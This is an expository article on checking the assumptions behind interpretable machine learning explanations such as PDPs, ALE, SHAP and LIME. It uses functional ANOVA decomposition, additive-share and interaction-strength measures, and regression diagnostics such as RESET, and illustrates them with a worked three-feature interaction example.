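# Model diagnostics for interpretable machine learning: checking the assumptions behind explanations

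## Why explanations need their own diagnostics

Interpretable machine learning is the study of methods that describe how a trained model arrives at its predictions. These methods are needed because many of the models that predict best, such as random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, have no parameters that a person can read as effects. A linear regression has one such parameter, a coefficient, for each feature (input variable). Most popular methods are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any model, because they only change the inputs and record how the outputs change. The result is a curve, a ranking or a short list of numbers, which is far simpler than the model. Model diagnostics for explanations are checks on whether that simplification has left out something important. The term comes from statistics, where diagnostics are the routine checks done after fitting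 a regression.

### What the common explanations compute and leave out

A trained model is a fixed prediction function $f$ that takes the values of features $x_1, \dots, x_p$ and returns a number. Much of current practice relies on five ways of summarising $f$.

A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction as one feature varies while the others keep their observed values. For feature $j$ and $n$ observations, its height at the value $v$ is

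$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\right),$$

where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for the values of all the other features in observation $i$. The averaging removes any difference between observations in how they respond to the feature.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) also give a curve for each feature. The method cuts the feature's range into short intervals. For the observations in each interval, it averages the change in prediction when the feature moves from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge, then adds these averages up from left to right. This keeps the evaluations close to real data when features depend on one another, but the curve is still an average, so it loses the same differences between observations.

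SHAP values explain a single prediction by assigning each feature a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. The shares are calculated using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. A feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features' values could become known. Because each feature gets only one number, you can't tell from SHAP values how much a feature contributes alone and how much it contributes only in combination with others.

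LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also explains one prediction. It samples inputs near that prediction's input, obtains the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions. A linear fit leaves out any curvature of $f$ within the neighbourhood and all of its behaviour outside it.

Permutation importance is the rise in the model's prediction error caused by shuffling one feature's values across observations. It does not measure the direction or shape of the feature's effect.

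Most of the information these methods lose is about interactions between features. A feature's main effect is the part of $f$ that depends on that feature alone, after averaging over the others. An interaction is a part of $f$ that depends on several features jointly and can't be written as a sum of functions of fewer features. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) points out that PDPs and ALE plots average out interactions, that SHAP and LIME give additive explanations that mix interactions with main effects, and that a feature's permutation importance includes all the interactions involving that feature.

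### A flat curve for a feature that moves every prediction

The same paper contains a small simulation that makes the problem concrete. Without its noise term, the function is

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \begin{cases} 3x_1 - 6x_2 & \text{if } x_3 < 0,\\ 3x_1 + 6x_2 & \text{if } x_3 \ge 0,\end{cases}$$

with three independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. For every observation, a change in $x_2$ moves the prediction with a slope of either +6 or −6, and $x_3$ determines which. No other feature comes close: the slope of $x_1$ is 3.

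The PDP of $x_2$ is easy to work out by hand. Fix $x_2$ at $v$ and average over the other two features. The term $3x_1$ averages to zero. Half of the observations have a negative $x_3$ and contribute $-6v$, the other half contribute $+6v$, and so

$$\mathrm{PD}_2(v) = 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-6v) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6v) = 0.$$

The curve is a horizontal line at zero. Two observations can both have $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, with a positive $x_3$ in the first and a negative $x_3$ in the second. Their predictions are 4.5 and −1.5, respectively. Changing $x_2$ to −0.5 in both swaps the predictions, so each moves by 6 while their average stays at 1.5.

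In an actual sample the halves are rarely equal, so the line tilts a little. If 104 of 200 observations had a non-negative $x_3$, for example, the exact function would give the line a slope of $6 \times (104-96)/200 = 0.24$. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 trees on 1,000 noisy observations from this process and computed the PDP on 200 of them. Their plot also shows almost no influence of $x_2$.

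Working through the other methods on the same function gives the values in this table.

| Explanation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP or ALE curve | line with slope 3 | flat | flat |
| SHAP values at the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| LIME coefficients close to that input | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 6 | 24 | 24 |

Every entry is correct by the definition of its method, but a reader could still draw a false conclusion from any row. The curves suggest a model that uses only $x_1$. The three SHAP values are equal, although $x_1$ acts alone and $x_2$ and $x_3$ act only as a pair; the Shapley rule splits the pair's joint contribution of 3 equally between them. The LIME coefficients are exact as long as the sampled neighbourhood stays on the positive side of $x_3$, but they don't show that the coefficient of $x_2$ changes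 sign on the other side. If the neighbourhood is widened to the whole range, that coefficient falls to zero. Permutation importance correctly identifies $x_2$ and $x_3$ as the features that matter most, but it counts their one shared effect twice. It also seems to contradict the flat curves, and neither result shows why.

An analyst who knows the formula can see all this immediately. With a real model, nobody has the formula, and the software draws the same flat curve for $x_2$ as it would for a feature that the model ignores. Molnar and colleagues write that "these methods do not indicate whether something is amiss."

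### How statisticians check a regression

Statisticians faced this problem much earlier. A linear regression models the outcome as $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p + \varepsilon$, and least squares returns coefficients for any data, whether or not the relation is linear. Reading the coefficients as effects requires assuming that the linear form is right, so that the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the values of the features. The usual tests also assume that the errors are independent, equally variable and roughly normal. Nobody can observe the errors, so statisticians estimate them with the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted outcomes, as Penn State's *SLR Model Assumptions* explains.

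The basic tool is a plot of the residuals against a feature. If the assumptions hold, the points scatter around zero without a pattern. *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example where the assumptions fail. The data are voltages from a thermocouple (a temperature sensor), and their curvature makes a quadratic a reasonable first choice. The residuals from the quadratic fit rise and fall in strong cycles with temperature, and their range is about fifty times that of the residuals from LOESS, a flexible smoother. NIST also recommends plotting residuals against every available variable, including those outside the model, because the lack of a pattern against one variable is no evidence about another.

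The standard demonstration of why such plots matter is Anscombe's quartet, four data sets of eleven points each that Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four have the same mean of $x$ (9), the same mean of $y$ (7.5), practically the same correlation (0.816) and the same fitted line, $y = 3 + 0.5x$. The residuals can be computed from the data in NIST's *An EDA/Graphics Example*. Ordered by $x$, the first set's residuals are −0.74, 0.18, 1.24, −1.68, −0.05, 1.31, 0.04, −0.17, 1.84, −1.92 and −0.04, which is ordinary scatter. The second set's are −1.90, −0.76, 0.13, 0.76, 1.14, 1.27, 1.14, 0.76, 0.13, −0.76 and −1.90, which form an arch because the points lie on a parabola. In the third set, a single outlier 3.24 above the line changes the slope from the value that the other ten points would give. The fourth set has ten points at $x = 8$ and one at $x = 19$, and that one point determines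 the slope.

The slope of 0.5 is therefore a fair summary of the first data set and a poor one of the other three, but an analyst cannot tell from the slope alone which case applies. For the other three sets, NIST calls the assumption of linearity "the fatal flaw in this analysis." The flat PDP of $x_2$ has the same problem. It is an accurate average, but whether the average means anything depends on a condition that the curve does not show.

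Plots need a practised eye, and statisticians also have formal tests. One of the best known is RESET, the regression equation specification error test, which goes back to Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*. Ramsey showed that several kinds of mistake in a regression, including omitted variables and a wrong functional form, leave the residuals normally distributed but with means that are no longer zero. The test looks for a systematic remainder of this kind. The analyst fits the regression and keeps the fitted values $\hat{y}$, then fits it again with $\hat{y}^2$ and $\hat{y}^3$ as extra features. If the original form was right, the extra terms have nothing to explain. An F statistic measures how much they help:

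$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_0 - \mathrm{RSS}_1)/q}{\mathrm{RSS}_1/(n-k)},$$

where $\mathrm{RSS}_0$ and $\mathrm{RSS}_1$ are the sums of squared residuals before and after, $q$ is the number of added terms and $k$ the number of coefficients in the larger regression. A large $F$ means that the linear form has missed something.

The teaching slides *Regression Specification Error Test* (2014) apply it to house prices, with lot size, floor area and number of bedrooms as features. In the original units $F$ is 4.67, above the critical value of 3.11, with a p-value of 0.012, so the linear form fails. After taking logarithms of the price and the two areas, $F$ drops to 2.57 with a p-value of 0.083, and the test no longer rejects at the five per cent level. (That is weaker than a clean bill of health; 0.083 is not a comfortable number.)

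RESET also misses some violations, including the interaction in the three-feature example. Fit a linear regression to plenty of data from that function and the fitted values come out as $3x_1$, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ have no linear relation with the outcome. The powers of the fitted values are then functions of $x_1$ alone. The residuals are $\pm 6x_2$, which no function of $x_1$ can help to predict, so the test has no power to find the interaction that dominates the data. *tests for rest of us* (2020), a post on an econometrics blog, notes that some people treat RESET as a general test of specification, but that it is more precisely a test for neglected non-linearities in the included features. A plot of the residuals against $x_2$ would reveal the problem as two straight lines crossing at zero, while plots against $x_1$ or $x_3$ would show a shapeless band. Checks on explanations, like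 RESET, detect the violations they were designed for and can miss others.

### Two proposals that share a word

Molnar and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in the July 2020 version of their paper on pitfalls. They wrote that conclusions from an explanation are valid only if someone has checked the simplifying assumptions behind it, and they named "model diagnostics" in classical statistics as the precedent. They dropped that sentence from the introduction of the later version, but still warned there that machine-learning models usually contain non-linear effects and higher-order interactions (those among three or more features), so linear or low-dimensional approximations can mislead.

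The demand still appears elsewhere in the later text, in a list of what users of an explanation method should have. Molnar and colleagues ask for a plausible construction, mathematical results that tie the method to stated goals, and practical guidance that would ideally include "diagnostic checks for violated assumptions." They think nearly every published method has a plausible construction, but that much work remains on the other two. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) make a related request in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a short history of the field from October of that year. They write that anyone who wants to infer something about the world from a model has to make structural or distributional assumptions, and that the field needs better tools for testing them.

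A year later, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) used the word differently. In their conference paper, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they propose using explanation methods themselves as diagnostics for the model. They compare these methods to a doctor's instruments. An x-ray finds fractures and a heart-rate monitor finds an irregular rhythm, but neither gives the doctor a general understanding of the patient's health. They argue that the claims made for explanation methods, such as "trust" or "debugging", are too broad, and that the methods should instead address narrow, answerable questions. Their running example is a model that detects tennis rackets in photographs. The developer worries that the model may rely on the presence of a player, and wants to know whether an explanation method can reveal that fault.

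Chen and colleagues separate faithfulness from usefulness. A faithful explanation meets its own technical objective, such as approximating the model well in a region, while a useful one helps people with the task at hand. To measure usefulness, researchers train some models with a fault and some without, then count how often the explanation leads people, or a simulated user, to judge correctly whether the fault is present. Chen and colleagues treat faithfulness as an easy first check before these more demanding experiments, and they call existing methods only "potential" diagnostics until the experiments have been done.

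They also describe a misreading that the three-feature example reproduces. People sometimes treat SHAP values as the coefficients of a local linear approximation, but the definition of SHAP does not guarantee that they behave this way. At the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), $x_2$ has a SHAP value of 1.5 and lies 0.5 above its mean. Dividing the first by the second suggests a slope of 3, but the true slope there is 6. The same calculation for $x_1$ correctly gives 3, because $x_1$ does not interact with the other features.

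The two proposals are compatible, and the second arguably depends on the first, just as an x-ray machine needs calibration before anyone uses its images to diagnose a fracture. But an x-ray machine that works on one patient will generally work on the next, whereas a PDP that perfectly describes an additive model (one without interactions) can fail completely on another model trained on the same data. A study showing that a method is useful for some task therefore cannot replace a check on the particular model and explanation, which is what Molnar and colleagues asked for. The study is still needed, since people may misuse an entirely faithful explanation.

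### What changes between regression and explanation

An explanation residual is the difference $f(x) - g(x)$ between the model's prediction $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, the prediction rebuilt from the explanation. Unlike a regression residual, it does not compare the model with data. An explanation can therefore pass every check and still describe a model that is wrong about the world. Test error and the older diagnostics are still needed to check the model's fit. In an extreme case, Molnar and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model (a sum of decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it) on 20 features of pure noise to predict an unrelated target. Average SHAP values correctly showed which features the model used, and permutation importance on fresh test data correctly showed that none of them helped it predict.

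The second change is that the residual no longer includes random error in the outcome. In regression, part of every residual is error that no model could remove, and tests such as RESET judge whether the rest is larger than chance would produce. A fitted model normally returns the same output for the same input, so if an explanation rebuilds 1.5 where the model predicts 4.5, the missing 3 is a real discrepancy. The explanation itself still has some randomness, since a PDP computed on 200 observations varies with the sample, as the slope of 0.24 above illustrates, but more computation or more data will shrink it. A significance test therefore loses most of its point. Hardly any flexible model is exactly additive or exactly linear, so with enough evaluations a test would reject nearly every simple explanation. It is more useful to measure how large the residual is and whether it is large in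 places the user cares about.

Third, the analyst can query the model at will. Anscombe's fourth data set has no observations between $x = 8$ and $x = 19$, so nobody can say what happens there without collecting more data from the process that produced it. A model will return a prediction for $x = 12$, or for a million values in between, given some computing time. The analyst can also hold two features still and move a third, which is seldom possible with real data. But the model may be extrapolating, that is, predicting for combinations of features that the data do not contain.

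The remedy also differs. A statistician changes a regression that fails its diagnostics, as with the logarithms in the house-price example, but when an explanation fails, the model may still be good, so the first thing to change is the explanation.

All of this requires an explanation that yields a prediction to compare with the model's, which permutation importance does not. SHAP values add up to the model's prediction by construction (at the input above, 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5), so the residual at the explained input is always zero and carries no information. Similarly, the line in Anscombe's fourth data set passes exactly through the one point that determines it. LIME supplies a small linear model, which the analyst can test on fresh inputs nearby. PDPs can be centred and added to the average prediction. In the three-feature example, the average prediction is zero and the sum is $3x_1 +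 0 + 0$. The explanation residual is then $+6x_2$ or $-6x_2$, which is the entire contribution of the pair that the curves left out.

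## Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

The curves in the three-feature example miss $\pm 6x_2$, and we can see from the formula that this remainder belongs to $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. Without a readable formula, an analyst needs a rule for assigning each part of a prediction to a feature or group of features. The standard rule is the functional ANOVA decomposition, also called the Hoeffding decomposition after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, who published the idea in 1948. ANOVA stands for analysis of variance, and the name fits because the rule also divides up the variance of the predictions.

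The decomposition is a sum with one term for every group of features:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots + f_{1\dots p}(x_1,\dots,x_p).$$

The decomposition starts with the constant $f_0$, then adds the main effects, the pairwise interactions, and so on up to one term that involves all $p$ features. It has $2^p$ terms in total, which is 8 for three features and more than a million for twenty.

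This equation alone doesn't determine the main effects and interactions, because effects can move from one term to another without changing any prediction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two binary features. Suppose the model returns 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise (a logical AND). One analyst writes this as $x_1x_2$ and reports an interaction with no main effects. Another writes it as $x_1 + x_2 - \mathrm{OR}(x_1,x_2)$, where OR is 1 if at least one feature is 1. This formula gives the same four predictions, but the second analyst reports two strong main effects with a negative interaction.

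### Building the terms one at a time

Functional ANOVA removes this freedom by assigning as much as possible to the smaller groups of features. Assume for now that the features are independent. The constant is the average prediction, $f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. For a main effect, fix one feature, average over all the others and subtract the constant:

$$f_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_j, X_{-j})] - f_0.$$

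For a pair, fix two features, average over the rest and subtract everything that the smaller groups already account for:

$$f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_j,x_k,X_{-jk})] - f_j(x_j) - f_k(x_k) - f_0.$$

Terms for larger groups of features are computed the same way. The last term includes every feature, so there are none left to average over. It equals $f$ minus all the other terms, so the whole sum equals $f$ exactly.

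Terms built this way satisfy a centring condition: each one except the constant averages to zero over any one of its features, whatever the values of its other features. We can check this for a pair by averaging $f_{jk}$ over $x_j$. The leading expectation becomes $f_0 + f_k(x_k)$, the main effect $f_j$ averages to zero, and the remaining terms cancel. Only one set of terms satisfies the condition, so it resolves the two analysts' disagreement. If all four combinations of the binary features are equally common, AND has a constant of 0.25, main effects of $\pm 0.25$, and an interaction of $+0.25$ when the features agree and $-0.25$ when they differ. OR has the same main effects and the same interaction with its sign reversed.

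The centring condition is also the reason that variances add up. Take any two different terms, such as $f_2$ and $f_{23}$. One of them must involve a feature that the other lacks, here $x_3$. Average their product over $x_3$ first, with everything else fixed. The term $f_2$ stays constant and $f_{23}$ averages to zero, so the product averages to zero as well. (Independence matters here, because otherwise fixing the other features would change the distribution of $x_3$.) The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and

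$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(f_j) + \sum_{j<k}\mathrm{Var}(f_{jk}) + \dots + \mathrm{Var}(f_{1\dots p}).$$

In the three-feature example, the average prediction is zero, so $f_0 = 0$. Fixing $x_1$ and averaging over the other features gives $f_1 = 3x_1$. Fixing $x_2$ gives $f_2 = 0$ because the positive and negative effects cancel, and fixing $x_3$ gives $f_3 = 0$ because $x_2$ averages to zero. Fixing both $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives $-6x_2$ or $+6x_2$, depending on the sign of $x_3$. This is the interaction term $f_{23}$, since $f_0$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are all zero. The other pairwise terms and the three-way term are zero. A uniform feature on $[-1, 1]$ has variance $1/3$, so the main effect of $x_1$ has variance $9/3 = 3$ and the interaction has variance $36/3 = 12$, for a total of 15.

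### Where the interaction ends up in each explanation

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) expresses both PDPs and SHAP values in terms of these components. A feature's PDP is the constant plus that feature's main effect, $f_0 + f_j(x_j)$. If the features are independent, the feature's ALE curve has the same shape.

For SHAP values (in the common version that averages over the unknown features without regard to the known ones) the formula is

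$$\phi_j(x) = f_j(x_j) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots + \frac{1}{p}f_{1\dots p}(x).$$

SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved, so each feature gets half of a two-way interaction or a third of a three-way one. At the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 3, and all three SHAP values are 1.5. If $x_3$ changes to −0.5, the interaction becomes −3 and the SHAP values become 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, so the value for $x_2$ changes sign even though $x_2$ itself is the same.

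Analysts often rank features by their average absolute SHAP value. In this example, that average is 1.5 for each of the three features, so a bar chart would show three equal bars, even though the interaction has four times the variance of the main effect of $x_1$.

The parts can also cancel within a single SHAP value. Hiabu and colleagues use the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ as an example, with two standardised features whose correlation is 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is therefore zero, and a reader would reasonably conclude that $x_1$ had no influence on this prediction. For importance rankings, Hiabu and colleagues suggest adding the absolute values of the components so that they cannot cancel. Shapley interaction indices give a separate number for each group of features.

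If the model predicts the true average outcome and the features are independent, the permutation importance of feature $j$, measured as the rise in mean squared error when $j$ is shuffled, is twice the summed variance of all the terms that involve $j$. Shuffling $j$ leaves the other terms unchanged and gives each term that involves $j$ a new value, uncorrelated with the old one, so the squared change is on average twice the term's variance. This formula accounts for the importances in the three-feature example: $2 \times 3 = 6$ for $x_1$, and $2 \times 12 = 24$ for each of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

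### The additive share

An analyst who wants to know whether one curve per feature is enough doesn't need all $2^p$ terms. It is enough to know how much of the variance the main effects reproduce. Write $f_{\mathrm{add}}$ for the constant plus all the main effects. The additive share is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{add}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - f_{\mathrm{add}}(X))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}.$$

It equals 1 for an additive model and $3/15 = 0.2$ for the three-feature example.

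Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) proposed the complementary quantity, interaction strength (IAS), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*. IAS is the squared error of the summed ALE main effects against the model's predictions, divided by the squared error of a constant. With independent features, it equals one minus the additive share, so it is 0.8 in the example. They chose ALE partly because the number of model evaluations per curve grows only linearly with the number of observations.

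The IAS values found for real models are mostly much lower than 0.8. The table gives IAS for three kinds of model that can represent interactions. Linear and additive models, which cannot, scored zero on every data set, as they should.

| Data set | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Boston house prices | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
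| Superconductors | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Abalone | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For bike rentals, the main effects account for at least 93 per cent of the variance in each model's predictions. For abalone, the support vector machine (a smooth non-linear model) and the random forest have the same mean squared error, 4.6, but IAS is 0.12 for the support vector machine and 0.30 for the random forest. A low IAS for one model therefore doesn't guarantee a low IAS for another model trained on the same data, even if the two are equally accurate.

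High IAS values do occur, as an example in the same paper shows. Molnar and colleagues searched for models that balance accuracy and simplicity in predicting the quality of 4,870 white wines on a scale from 0 to 10. The most accurate, a gradient-boosting model with deep trees, had an average absolute error of 0.41 and an IAS of 0.64. The best model with an IAS of at most 0.2 had an error of 0.52. One curve per feature would capture about 36 per cent of the variance in the most accurate model's predictions.

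IAS combines interactions of every order into one number, so an analyst cannot use it to judge whether adding two-feature plots would be enough. Computing the individual terms exactly usually takes too much computation, except for models that are sums of small trees. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of two trees, one using two features and the other using three different ones. Decomposing each tree separately requires 10 averages, compared with 31 if the model is treated as an arbitrary function of five features.

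### Why summed PDPs are the best additive summary

If the features are independent and the aim is to reproduce the model's predictions with a sum of curves, replacing the flat PDP of $x_2$ with another curve cannot reduce the error. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that no other sum has a smaller mean squared error than the average prediction plus the centred PDPs. They present this as a known property of functional ANOVA that they have made explicit.

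The proof is short once the centring condition is in place. Let $a(x) = a_0 + \sum_j a_j(x_j)$ be any competing additive summary, with curves of any shape. Its error splits into two parts:

$$f - a = (f - f_{\mathrm{add}}) + (f_{\mathrm{add}} - a).$$

The first bracket contains only interactions. The second contains only a constant and functions of single features. Multiply an interaction by a function of one feature $x_j$. The interaction involves at least one other feature, and averaging over that feature first gives zero. Every such product therefore averages to zero, as does an interaction multiplied by a constant, and the squared errors add:

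$$\mathbb{E}[(f-a)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-f_{\mathrm{add}})^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f_{\mathrm{add}}-a)^2].$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $a$. The second reaches its minimum of zero when $a = f_{\mathrm{add}}$. Since each centred PDP is a main effect, adding up the PDPs gives this optimum.

The three-feature example illustrates the theorem. If an analyst replaces the flat curve of $x_2$ with a line of slope $c$, the mean squared error becomes $12 + c^2/3$, so any nonzero slope makes the summary worse. Stretching or shrinking the existing curves cannot help either, so refitting their coefficients to the model's predictions should bring no gain beyond chance.

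"Best" here means best among sums of one-feature curves, and in the example it is still poor. The missing 80 per cent comes from the model's interactions, so no additive explanation can recover it. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that explaining a complex model additively loses the same information as fitting an additive model in the first place. This is true if the complex model has learned the true average outcome. Otherwise, the additive explanation approximates the complex model, while the fitted additive model approximates the data. The complex model also still uses its interactions to predict, even though the explanation omits them.

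The theorem can fail when the features are dependent. The best additive approximation still exists, but the analyst may have to find it by direct optimisation. The R package *midr* does this with Iwasawa and Matsumori's maximum interpretation decomposition, which chooses all the terms up to a given order so as to minimise the variation they leave unexplained. A solution always exists but need not be unique (*midr*, 2025).

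### The same formula on different data

Every term of the decomposition is an average, so it depends on the distribution of the features as well as on $f$. Suppose that $x_3$ in the three-feature example were negative for only one observation in ten. The model has not changed, but the average slope of $x_2$ is now $0.9 \times 6 - 0.1 \times 6 = 4.8$. The variance of the main effect of $x_2$ rises from 0 to 7.68, the variance of the interaction falls from 12 to 4.32, and the additive share rises from 0.2 to 0.71. A PDP of $x_2$ would show a steep line that describes most observations well but is badly wrong for the remaining tenth, where the slope is $-6$.

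When features depend on one another, averaging over each separately gives weight to combinations that never occur. In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a generalised functional ANOVA for this case, which uses a weight function $w(x)$, ideally the density of the data. The terms must minimise the weighted squared error, and each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its own features. Two main effects may still be correlated, so the variance of their sum need not equal the sum of their variances. The ALE decomposition obeys a different condition, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes, so its terms need not match Hooker's when features are dependent.

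Lengerich and colleagues developed an algorithm, called purification, that computes Hooker's decomposition for tree-based models. These models are constant within bins, so a table can hold each pairwise effect. The algorithm moves the weighted average of each row from the table into one feature's main effect, does the same with the columns for the other feature, and repeats until all the averages are zero, without changing the model's predictions. For the AND function with equal weights, the table starts with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The row averages of 0 and 0.5 move to the main effect of $x_1$, leaving (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). The column averages of −0.25 and 0.25 then move to the main effect of $x_2$, leaving the pure interaction, (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). The average of the first main effect, 0.25, then moves to the constant.

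On real data, purification can change the effects substantially. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified interaction of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed the anomaly. Lengerich and colleagues also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a score of the risk of reoffending that informs bail decisions in the United States. They purified these models with several weightings, including equal weights for all combinations and the frequencies in the training data. The strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weighting, so an audit based on those effects would depend on which weighting was used. They recommend weighting by the true distribution of the data, but this has to be estimated, and estimates are unreliable when there are many features.

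Even with a perfect estimate, an analyst has to choose between two kinds of decomposition, which Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*. A marginal decomposition averages over the other features regardless of the values held fixed, while a conditional one averages only over values that occur together with the fixed values. A feature that the model ignores has a main effect of zero in the marginal version, but it can have a non-zero effect in the conditional version if it is related to a feature that the model does use. The marginal version therefore suits questions about the model, and the conditional version suits questions about associations in the data.

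### Interactions that depend on the output scale

Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, before converting it to a probability $p$. Consider a model with two binary features and log-odds of $-4 + 2a + 2b$. The model is additive in log-odds, since switching on $a$ always adds 2. The probabilities are 0.018 when both features are 0, 0.119 when one of them is 1, and 0.5 when both are 1. In probability, switching on $a$ adds 0.10 if $b$ is 0 and 0.38 if $b$ is 1. The difference of 0.28 is an interaction, and it comes entirely from the conversion. If the four combinations are equally common, the additive share is 1 in log-odds and 0.86 in probability.

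The same effect occurs in models other than classifiers. The product $x_1x_2$ is a standard example of an interaction, but its logarithm, $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, has no interaction. Lengerich and colleagues ran their algorithm on mixtures of the two functions, with both features uniform between 0 and 1, and found no interaction for the pure logarithm. Even the plain product is mostly additive on this range, with an additive share of 6/7. If the features range from −1 to 1 instead, the share is zero.

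Survival analysis models the time until an event such as death. The standard Cox model is additive in the logarithm of the hazard, which is the momentary risk of the event. Langbein and colleagues prove that, when the features are independent, the same model has interactions in the hazard itself and in the survival probability. For example, if two risk factors each double the hazard, a patient with both has four times the baseline hazard, whereas adding the two increases would give three times.

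Changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. In an additive model, a given change in $x_2$ moves the prediction in the same direction whatever the values of the other features, and an increasing transformation of the output preserves that direction. In the three-feature example, the direction depends on $x_3$, so no increasing transformation can make that model additive.

Which scale to use depends on the question. A doctor weighing the chance of a complication against a treatment's side effects needs the probability, and it matters to that decision that one risk factor adds almost four times as much to the probability when the other is already present. Someone who wants to know whether the model has learned a special rule for a combination of features should prefer log-odds, because an interaction on that scale cannot come from the conversion to probabilities.

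Log-odds are a problem for tree ensembles, though, because these often return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The log-odds are then infinite, and the software has to cut them off at an arbitrary limit. On one data set where 60 per cent of the predictions were at these extremes, Selbæk and Hammer measured an additive share of −2.11, meaning that the summed curves did far worse than a constant. They attribute the result entirely to the cut-off, and advise anyone working in log-odds to report the fraction of predictions at the extremes.

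## Testing how much of a model an explanation reproduces

The additive share describes a model, whichever explanation an analyst happens to use. To check a particular explanation, the analyst can rebuild the model's predictions from it and see how close they come. This means computing the explanation on one part of the data, turning it into a function $g$ that returns a prediction for any input, and comparing $g$ with $f$ on observations that played no part in either step. The score is the share of the variance of the model's predictions that $g$ reproduces:

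$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x^{(i)}) - g(x^{(i)})\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x^{(i)}) - \bar f\right)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. A score of 1 means that every explanation residual is zero. Guessing the average prediction every time scores 0, and a negative score is worse than that guess. The summed PDPs of the three-feature example score 0.2, which is also its additive share.

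*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) proposed evaluating explanations "as if they were models", by their fidelity (how well they match the model's predictions) and their accuracy (how well they predict the observed outcomes). Diagnostics for explanations need to measure fidelity. Selbæk and Hammer have since turned the idea into a procedure that treats PDPs, ALE, SHAP and LIME as similarly as possible.

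### From explanation to prediction

PDPs and ALE plots need little conversion to produce predictions. Selbæk and Hammer centre each curve, read its height at the observation's value of that feature, sum the heights, and add one constant to get the average right. They fit nothing else because a flexible model trained on the curve heights could relearn interactions that the curves do not contain, and the score would then partly measure that model's ability.

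SHAP and LIME return numbers for individual observations, so their output doesn't include a value for a new input. For SHAP, Selbæk and Hammer plot each feature's SHAP values against the feature's values in the training observations. They divide the feature's range into 20 bins with roughly equal numbers of observations, average the SHAP values within each bin, and join the averages with straight lines. LIME's coefficients are slopes, so Selbæk and Hammer first multiply each one by the difference between the feature's value and its mean. For example, a coefficient of 6 at $x_2 = 0.5$, where the mean is zero, becomes a contribution of 3. They then follow the same steps as for SHAP.

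Binning the SHAP values discards information. In the three-feature example, observations near $x_2 = 0.5$ have SHAP values for $x_2$ of about 1.5 or −1.5, depending on $x_3$, and these average to zero within the bin. The SHAP curves therefore add up to $3x_1$ and score 0.2, as the PDPs do. The test scores only the curve that a reader would draw through the SHAP values, not the individual values.

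Selbæk and Hammer show that one way of avoiding the binning does not test SHAP values at all. It predicts at a new input by adding up the SHAP values of each nearby training observation and averaging the sums, with more weight on closer observations. The model's prediction for an observation already fixes that observation's sum, so the procedure only averages the model's predictions at neighbouring points. For example, replacing the three SHAP values of 1.5 at the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with 100, −100 and 4.5 leaves the sum at 4.5, so the score does not change. The same approach is valid for LIME, because each local model is a function that can give a prediction at the new input.

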